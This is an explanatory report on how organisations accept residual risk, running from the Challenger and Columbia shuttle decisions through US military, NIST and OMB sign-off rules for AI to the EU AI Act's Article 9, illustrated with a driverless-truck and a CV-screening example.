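On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers in Utah advised NASA managers in a telephone conference not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap opened, but a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real joint, the second ring became less dependable after 0.17 seconds.

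George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. Some evidence supported him, because gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's people left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the advice, and one of them signed a fax recommending launch.

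Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready. That evening he was instead trying to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't. If NASA had set a temperature limit when no launch was imminent, the managers who wanted to launch would have had to argue for an exception.

The Rogers Commission established who knew about the objection before the launch:

| Who | What they knew |
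|---|---|
| Thiokol's four managers | Their engineers still opposed the launch |
| Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz | Thiokol had first advised against launching, and its representative at the launch site still wanted a delay |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait for 53°F, but the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich (Level II), Jesse Moore (Level I), the launch director and the director of the launch site | Nothing about the objection |

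Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about half past eleven that night. They told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, and he decided to go ahead. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered them a Level III issue that Level III had resolved.

The commission thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would have waited. People tend to say such things after an accident, and an earlier warning had not stopped the flights. In August 1985 headquarters received a detailed briefing on O-ring damage, which the commission thought alarming enough to require action before the next flight. But that briefing included a recommendation that it was safe to fly. The engineers who knew the joint best had plainly objected to the launch, and their objection would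 have been much harder to overlook.

### The engineers' charts

The engineers may also have made their case badly. That night the managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, later criticised the engineers for not charting damage against temperature for all the flights.

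Boisjoly and other defenders of the engineers reply that Tufte's own version of the chart measures the wrong thing. They say it combines several kinds of damage into one score, although the engineers were worried about gas blowing past the ring. They also say it mixes the temperature of the rings with that of the air and relies on figures the engineers did not have that night. Boisjoly had been asking since October for more data on how the rings behaved in the cold.

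The reply is convincing on the question of blame. The engineers' main point did not depend on a trend, since Challenger's joints would be some 20 degrees colder than any that had flown, and nobody could say what would happen at that temperature. Still, when the others on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". A chart of all 24 flights might have made the temperature gap visible to a manager who kept asking for numbers.

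### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that their answers ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Marshall's engineers put the risk from the main engines alone at 1 in 300, while their managers again said 1 in 100,000.

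A NASA document justified the low risk figures on the basis that, for a vehicle with people on board, the chance of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The 24 safe flights before Challenger did not show that the managers were right. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers believed, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%.

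Feynman also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the rings had eroded a third of the way to the depth at which they failed in a test. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Such a bridge is not three times as strong as it needs to be, because its beams should not crack at all.

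### Normalisation of deviance

The commission concluded that experienced people went on accepting this risk because they "got away with it last time", reasoning that Feynman likened to Russian roulette. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, which would mean they gambled with other people's lives.

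The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same suspicion. For her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she looked for misconduct, and chose the three most controversial apparent breaches of the rules to study in depth. What she found, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". She called the process behind them the normalisation of deviance, and described a sequence that kept repeating:

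1. A part behaves in a way its design does not allow, as when gas burns an O-ring.
2. Officials formally record that the risk has increased.
3. Engineers study the damage and conclude that the part can tolerate it.
4. Managers accept the risk, and what was a deviation becomes the new standard.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which seems to confirm that they were right.

When worse damage appears, people compare it with the new standard rather than the original design, so each step looks small. This can happen without anyone lying or knowingly gambling. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) agreed with Vaughan and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette as hindsight. A player knows that the next shot may kill him, whereas the prevailing view among NASA's managers was that they were "just eroding rubber O-rings".

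Vaughan's account fits 1983 and 1984 well but the last months before the Challenger launch less well. In the earlier period, managers obtained the waiver they needed and took the O-ring damage of February 1984 to the headquarters review, which accepted the risk. In the last months, Marshall withheld the launch constraint from Level II, in violation of NASA's written requirements, and Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who said the old experience no longer applied. Pressure from NASA, Thiokol's customer, explains the managers' decision better than habit does.

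An organisation can discipline people who break its rules, but that will not prevent an accident if people are following the rules. In that case, they need a limit they cannot move themselves, or a reviewer who still compares the damage with the original design. The Columbia board added that its emphasis on the organisation did not excuse individuals, who "always must assume responsibility for their actions".

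### Foam, and a slide about foam

Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank for years, which the design did not allow. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the left bipod ramp on about 10% of the flights for which pictures existed. NASA came to call foam strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002, a large piece from the same ramp damaged part of a booster. Managers had classed earlier cases as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status.

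Three months later, foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage with a model based on earlier tests and presented the results to managers in slides. Tufte criticized one of these slides in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*. Its title referred to the "conservatism" of the test data, which a busy reader would take as good news. The engineers disclosed only at the bottom, in the smallest type, that the strike was far outside the range of the tests. The foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch test pieces, so the tests gave almost no basis for the reassuring title.

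Tufte also noticed that the engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times on this slide without saying clearly how much they meant. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. The slide dealt with the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had struck the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. NASA had never tested what foam from the bipod ramp would do to that edge. The foam made a hole there, and on re-entry hot air came through the hole and melted the wing from the inside.

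The board thought the most compelling reason for the poor communication was that the engineers assessing the damage had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. One slide shouldn't get too much of the blame, because a better one would have helped only if it had reached those managers and they had been willing to act on it.

NASA's risk estimates also left out such failures. Tufte later told a group of NASA's risk analysts that faulty analysis on the ground accounted for about 1.3 of the two accidents in 113 flights. By his estimate, their model left out about 65% of the risk shown by the shuttle's record. How much of that risk to attribute to the ground rather than the vehicle is a judgment, but two losses in 113 flights is about 1 in 57, worse than even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

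### Asking the people on board

Near the end of his appendix, Feynman wrote that astronauts, like test pilots, "should know their risks" (reproduced in Laboratorium, 2003). He thought NASA's exaggerated claims had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner. One of Challenger's crew, Christa McAuliffe, was a schoolteacher. Even the professional astronauts knew less than they should have. After the accident, John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, called the O-ring joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

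NASA later formally required the risk takers' consent. Under the 2012 edition of its rules for managing space flight programmes, NASA can accept a residual risk to human safety only if an independent technical authority agrees that the risk is acceptable, the people who will take the risk formally consent to it, and the responsible manager formally accepts it. An official spokesperson and the chain of command can together consent on the risk takers' behalf.

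The technical authority partly addresses a complaint that investigators had made since Challenger, that NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. In 2002 a task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch. The Columbia board did not consider this proposal perfect, but it wanted an independent body with the power to stop a flight.

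A spokesperson's consent is weaker than the crew's, because an astronaut office that wants to keep flying has its own reasons to agree. Even so, a rule like this would probably have sent the 1983 waiver to Young, who could have asked why a joint without a dependable backup was going into space. If he had been given Lunney's answer, that the second ring would work except in rare cases, he might well have signed too.

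## Named risk acceptors in US defence and federal agencies

Investigators of the Challenger accident knew whom to question about the 1983 booster waiver because Michael Weeks had signed it, but his signature did not prevent the launch. The US government still relies heavily on such signatures. The armed forces require higher-ranking signatories for larger risks. Federal agencies need a senior official to sign for the security of each computer system, and a 2025 memo added a separate signature requirement for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

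### A rank for each level of risk

Military engineers assess hazards with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. They give each hazard one of four severity categories and a probability level, and a matrix combines the two into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. Under the 2015 version of Pentagon acquisition policy, the programme manager accepts low and medium risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, accepts serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones.

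Suppose the Army buys driverless supply trucks whose software sometimes fails to recognise a person lying in the road. A truck could kill someone, so the severity is "catastrophic". Engineers expect a death at some point in a truck's life, so the probability is "occasional". They then add a separate radar that can apply the brakes, and judge a death to be unlikely but possible, or "remote". After more work they might call it "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million.

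| The truck | Probability | Risk level | Who accepts | Must the user representative agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first designed | Occasional | High | Top acquisition official | Yes |
| With separate radar braking | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer | Yes |
| After more work | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager | No |

The matrix has no "low" cell for a catastrophic hazard, so an official could not be told that a potentially fatal fault is a "low" risk. A risk of death is at least medium unless the Army eliminates the hazard, and training and warning signs do not count as elimination.

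The system is weaker at the border between serious and medium risk. When engineers change "remote" to "improbable", the decision passes to the programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule. Under the standard, engineers should preferably use data on how often a hazard occurs, but they may choose a level from its verbal descriptions when they have none. For a new kind of truck they may have very little data, so one optimistic judgment about a rare event can determine who accepts the risk.

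The official also needs to know whether the probability refers to one truck or to the whole fleet. If each truck has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone during its life, a death is remote for any one truck, but the chance of at least one death across 1,000 trucks is about 40%. The standard describes each probability level separately for single items and fleets, but a summary with only the word "remote" would not show which description applies.

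The user representative is a command or agency that represents the system's users or, during a test, the people the test exposes to the risk. It must be at the same level as the official accepting the risk, and must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This resembles NASA's consent rule and has a similar weakness, because a commander who badly wants the trucks may agree too readily. Civilians who cross the road have no representative. The users' representative also doesn't have to agree to a medium risk, even though the truck can still kill a user at that level.

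### When nobody can estimate the probability

Software gets extra treatment because, as the Department of Defense concedes, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers look instead at how much control the software has:

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls something dangerous, and nothing can reliably step in before an accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** an independent safety mechanism has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays.
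3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software's commands need something else to complete them, or people use its information for critical decisions, and in both cases there are independent backups.
4. **Influential:** the software informs an operator, who does not have to act to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies safety information.

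The truck's software is in category 1 without the radar and probably in category 2 with it. Because the hazard is catastrophic, the Army must in either case analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. In category 3 it could leave out the code analysis.

If the programme skips any of this work, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a case for the top acquisition official, who alone can accept a high risk. This rule is probably the most useful idea in the standard for people who approve AI, because missing evidence counts against the system. On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof fell instead on the people who argued against launching.

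The required tasks work best for code that people wrote line by line. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, and an engineer could read all the code around them without finding out when the truck will fail to detect a person. The safety tests would help, but programme staff could complete every task and still know less than their paperwork implies. AcqNotes, a guide to defence acquisition, dates the current version of the standard to September 2023.

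If accident reports or user complaints show that a risk is higher than people thought, the revised risk needs the appropriate official's acceptance under the standard. But the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever that official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This merges the two ideas that van Lier and colleagues separate, since it leaves no way to say that an official accepted an unacceptable risk.

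### Authorisation to operate

Federal agencies manage computer security and privacy risks under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which is separate from NIST's AI framework. A senior manager, called the authorising official, decides whether to authorise each system. The official receives the system's security and privacy plans, reports from the people who assessed its safeguards, a dated list of planned repairs and an executive summary. The official can refuse, or can authorise the system with conditions and an expiry date.

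The authorising official's designated representative can approve the assessment plan, analyse the package and help decide how to respond to the risks, but accepting the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials". The authorising official also can't be the system's owner, so if the benefits agency used this arrangement, the head of claims could not accept the risk of a system she runs.

The framework also lets the system's owner attach an addendum disputing an assessor's finding, but not change the finding itself. Under this rule, the vendor's product manager could not have removed the tester's proviso about experienced reviewers from the assessment report. He could still have left it out of the executive summary, where a busy official would look first.

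Authorisation to operate covers only part of the risk from AI. A system can keep its data secure and still wrongly reject thousands of claims.

### AI that affects rights or safety

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dealt with that other part in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The benefits agency's system would almost certainly qualify. The memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. It does cover pilots, but a small, short pilot that the agency's chief AI officer has certified needs to follow the minimum practices only where practicable.

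Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments must go to the person who accepts the risk, who then signs.

OMB wants agencies to place this decision at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably with an official who answers for the results of the programme that uses the AI. In the benefits agency, that would be the head of claims. There is a case for choosing her, because she understands the work and can hire more reviewers if the system needs them. But she also has a backlog to clear, and NIST's security rules would disqualify her for being too close to the system. The OMB memo also has no equivalent of the military scale, which sends larger risks to higher ranks.

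The memo is stricter about exceptions. Only the chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must explain in writing why following the practice would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary. Agencies can set stricter rules. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

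An agency that wants to skip the independent review needs a waiver from its chief AI officer and has to tell the public. But if it completes the review and learns that 800 people a year will wrongly lose their payments, a middle manager may be able to accept that risk without any public notice. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report, for each high-impact use, whether they tested the system, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can appeal, but not who accepted the risk or how much risk was left.

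### What agencies did by the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, which include AI that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

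Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at one of its laboratories, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may well be correct, because an office assistant seldom determines anyone's rights. But reclassification also removes all the minimum practices at once, which makes it a much easier way to avoid them than a waiver.

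Several departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, had not posted an updated inventory when FedScoop published its report. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity by face matching, so that department's missing inventory matters more than a missing form for an office tool.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool that draws lessons from documents. The department's inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, so the officer apparently waived a requirement that did not apply. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach, and thinks they could show how risk management is going in practice. For now, the reclassifications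 probably show more about that than the waivers do.

Auditors have found problems with the classifications too. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI by the April deadline. In September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed a better way to classify such uses and a board to govern AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Officials cannot accept the risk of a high-impact system if nobody has identified it as high-impact.

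*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report that found hundreds of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service, some with risks that the agency had not yet assessed. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax also found inconsistencies in how the agency tracks its data-quality checks for high-impact AI. If those records are unreliable, the person who signs off on the risk has little way of knowing whether anyone checked the data.

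The memo's definition of "high-impact" is also open to interpretation. It includes decisions that affect access to employment, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The advice depends on the assumption that a person makes the decision and the AI only helps. That is reasonable if a recruiter reads every application, but much less so if she reads only the 20 that the software ranked highest.

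OMB's guidance also has gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. An agency could therefore comply with all of it and still leave its signatory uninformed about a serious privacy risk.

### Whether a signature secures accountability

A signature shows who had the authority to accept a risk, but accountability also requires someone to question that person. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) defines authority as permission to commit an organisation, and accountability as a duty to explain one's actions to a forum that can question and evaluate them. In federal agencies, inspectors general do much of this questioning. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months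 of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a study which found that their offices in Cabinet departments have shrunk by an average of 19% since the end of 2024 and are producing fewer reports. This leaves fewer people to question the officials who accept risk.

A risk acceptance can also remain in force after the facts behind it have changed. NIST lets an organisation drop the expiry date if its monitoring is good enough to keep the authorising official informed. The official must then review the risk at set intervals, but the organisation decides how formally. This is better than reviewing a large file every few years if the monitoring is good, but otherwise the official may routinely renew the acceptance without any new information. M-25-21 requires agencies to schedule reassessments of high-impact AI, but it sets no date on which the original acceptance expires.

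Under another NIST rule, an agency can leave a flaw off its list of planned repairs once the authorising official accepts it as residual risk. The flaw remains in the assessment report and staff should watch for changes, but nobody has a deadline for fixing it, so the risk is easy to forget.

Such decisions can add up. Ernest Blankson, a cybersecurity specialist who has worked for federal agencies, warned in an October 2025 article for the professional body ISC2 that signing a memo can become a habit. Each risk looks tolerable alone, but an attacker may use several weaknesses in sequence. Suppose an agency has accepted 30 flaws, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious breach in a year. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one breach is:

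1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

An official who signed for all 30, one at a time, may never have seen that figure. Blankson recommends a central register of accepted risks, monthly reviews, and a dashboard that shows leaders whether the number of memos is falling. He writes from experience and gives no data on how well this works, but a register takes little effort to keep, and an agency can't add up its accepted risks without one.

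NIST's process partly addresses the way separate risks add up. Authorising officials consult whoever oversees risk across the organisation before they decide, and report their decisions so that others can see them in context. The military matrix, however, rates one hazard at a time. A programme manager could accept forty medium risks on the same truck, each within his authority, and the matrix would not show that together they made the truck more dangerous than a single high risk would.

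Approvers may also be unable to question what they receive. Hill describes a case in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves it. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but an important assumption is lost along the way, which Hill calls "qualification attrition". A one-page summary can keep the crucial conditions that a long report buries, so length is not the main problem. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens, but there is a clear example from before AI, when NASA reduced an 18-page O-ring analysis to one chart without temperatures.

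Hill cites earlier research which found that formal responsibility can fall on people with little knowledge of a system or control over it. If an agency takes "lowest appropriate level" too literally, the risk may be accepted by a low-ranking signatory who did not understand the model and could not have delayed its launch.

The best argument for signatures is that they give a named person a reason to ask questions. A sole signatory who expects to face an inspector general cannot assume, as a committee member can, that somebody else has read the assessment report. But in the Challenger case, signing did not make Weeks, or the Thiokol manager who signed the launch recommendation, find out enough, perhaps because neither expected anyone to check what he had known.

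An agency could strengthen that reason by asking the signatory to write a few sentences on what could go wrong and what the decision depends on. If NASA had asked for this in 1983, some of its managers would have written that the second O-ring would almost always work, and an engineer could have corrected them. Writing this would take ten minutes, and it would give a later inquiry a record of what the signatory understood about the risk, as well as their name.

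### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has moved towards faster approval. In the department's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. He listed authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles. The strategy also provides for a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

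If driverless trucks would spare drivers from roadside bombs, every month of extra testing exposes more drivers to them, and an official who accepts a risk should take that into account. But whether to accept the risk depends on the truck, the road and the fault. A general instruction that speed matters more settles the question before the signatory has looked at any of them, and makes it harder to refuse. The board's waivers would be easier to defend if each had a named official, a written reason and an expiry date.

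Under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human input, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research at the first and the head of acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. This process places the decision at a higher level than the ordinary safety standard does, but each approver can assume that another has examined the weak point. Because the directive is department policy rather than statute, a board that can waive non-statutory requirements might also be able to waive this one.

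The review does not cover software that only recommends targets to people, and the role of such software in a strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran is disputed. Palantir's AI-based Maven system helped the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude models at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the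 strike (The Next Web, June 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so there was no official public account of who approved the target or what that person knew about the age of the intelligence.

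## What the law requires in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies to judge whether the residual risk of "high-risk" AI systems is acceptable. These are systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among them. California's SB 53 only requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage risk.

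Suppose a software company (the "provider" under the Act) sells a tool that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. An employer (the "deployer") uses it on 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from qualified people. From its tests, the provider estimates that the tool would wrongly reject 100 of these 2,000, or 5%. But 200 of the qualified applicants have taken a long career break, many of them to raise children. The tool would reject 40 of these, or 20%, compared with 60 of the other 1,800, or about 3%.

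### Article 9, clause by clause

The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to repeat four steps throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
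3. Evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks found in step 1.

In the first step, the provider should discover the problem with career breaks. In the second, it should consider employers who let the tool reject people without anyone looking at the CV, even if the instructions forbid this. The fourth step refers only to the first, so on a literal reading the provider must estimate the risk from these careless employers but need not do anything about it. A later clause requires providers to reduce the risks they identified and evaluated in all the steps, and a court might well decide that this includes the risk from careless employers. The Commission's 2021 draft was clearer because it explicitly included foreseeable misuse when judging whether risk was acceptable.

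Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This could exclude a risk that nobody knows how to reduce, even though somebody ought to accept or refuse that kind of residual risk. The limit may matter little in practice, since a provider can reduce most risks at least slightly by telling the employer about them. Paragraph 4 requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact. For example, deleting dates from CVs could hide career breaks but might make the tool less accurate for everyone.

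Under paragraph 5, the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The provider can't use the 5% average to justify the 20% rejection rate, or approve ten small hazards separately without considering their total. It must first remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and also give employers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning about career breaks would not be enough if the provider could retrain the model.

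The clause does not specify who within the provider makes the judgment. The duty falls on the company, so in principle any employee could make the judgment, and the article requires no signature or minimum rank. The US military standard would at least refer a serious risk to a senior official. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) pointed out that most providers would also certify their own compliance under the Commission's proposal.

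The Act does not define "acceptable" either. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. The closest thing to an acceptance criterion is in paragraph 8, which requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The provider could decide before testing that the tool must not reject any group at more than twice the rate of the others, but it would be choosing that limit itself and could equally set it at ten times the rate.

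Job applicants have no say in any of this. Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but the provider can do so without speaking to them. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed involving "experts and external stakeholders" in risk reduction when relevant, but the final article leaves out that proposal.

### What the employer learns

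The 2021 draft included the sentence "Those residual risks shall be communicated to the user." Here, "user" meant the organisation using the system, in this case the employer. The current Article 9 no longer includes that sentence.

Article 13 partly replaces it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must supply clear and comprehensive instructions for use. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may create risks. The employer should therefore learn that the tool is less reliable for people with career breaks. But the provider does not have to explain how much residual risk it judged acceptable, or why.

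Suppose the provider cannot fully fix the model, so it instructs employers to have a recruiter reread every rejected CV that shows a long career break. It expects recruiters to reinstate 30 of the 40 people, which would leave 70 wrongful rejections a year, and judges this acceptable. The employer receives the instruction without the estimate and never decides how many wrongful rejections it would accept. Its busy recruiters skim the CVs and reinstate only 10 people, so 90 wrongful rejections remain, 20 more than the provider accepted.

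The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. An employer that ignores an instruction altogether would probably break these rules, but the rules don't require an employer to decide whether 90 wrongful rejections are tolerable.

Public bodies and private firms providing public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, according to a 2024 summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must do the same. A city council that used the hiring tool would have to write such an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it used the tool on far more people. This distinction is hard to defend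 for hiring, because applicants face the same risk in both cases.

### How much risk reduction is enough

The 2021 draft told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable, because a company can always add one more safeguard. They preferred a standard of reasonableness, borrowed from the law of negligence, which weighs four things:

- how likely the harm is
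- how severe it would be
- what the precaution costs
- how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity

Speed limits are their example of the last factor. Driving at five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless.

Suppose retraining the hiring tool costs €50,000 and spares 30 applicants a year from wrongful rejection. Paying staff to reread every rejected CV costs another €200,000 a year and spares 5 more applicants, at €40,000 per applicant. An "as far as possible" standard would require both measures and a search for further ones. A reasonableness test would clearly require the retraining but might not require the rereading.

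The EU had already tried the stricter approach with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a safety standard that let manufacturers consider cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that the bodies certifying devices then no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Companies still weighed costs, and the rule gave them a reason to hide the calculation from the certifying bodies.

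A system should not go on sale if its risk is still unreasonably large for its benefits after the provider has done everything feasible to reduce it.

One objection is that people disagree about how to weigh cost against harm. A provider might call €40,000 per applicant grossly excessive, but someone who lost a job paying that much a year might disagree. Judges find such comparisons difficult, and engineers would have to make them before anyone has used the system. Companies also have an interest in overestimating costs and underestimating harm. A strict rule may at least discourage the most careless companies.

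Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept much of this, but reply that the strict rule only moves the decision elsewhere. Under the 2021 draft, companies would have had to reduce risk only as far as the "state of the art", which in practice may mean whatever large technology firms do. Technical standards bodies, where industry insiders predominate, would have had great influence over questions about human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose that companies skip a precaution only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, a test that engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". They also propose that regulators give guidance and that affected people have a say.

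Their case is convincing when a company must show its reasoning to someone independent. Without that check, the company could easily interpret "reasonable" to suit itself. The test also barely accounts for fairness. The provider keeps the €200,000 it saves, while the five applicants bear the harm and may all belong to the group that the tool already treats worst.

The final Act adopted "technically feasible" from the Parliament's version, but left out that version's requirement that a risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Teichmann reads the "as low as reasonably practicable" test into Article 9 anyway. This reading would make the law more workable, but Article 9 doesn't mention disproportionate cost, and the Commission rejected the same test for medical devices.

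### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties applies to the hiring tool yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due in August. These are the dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
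| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

An employer that uses the tool today must still obey general discrimination and data protection laws. Its main relevant duty under the AI Act is to help its recruiters understand AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty too, so employers no longer have to ensure that staff know enough and need only take measures to support their learning. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply will also be largely exempt from them unless their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to start selling before December 2027.

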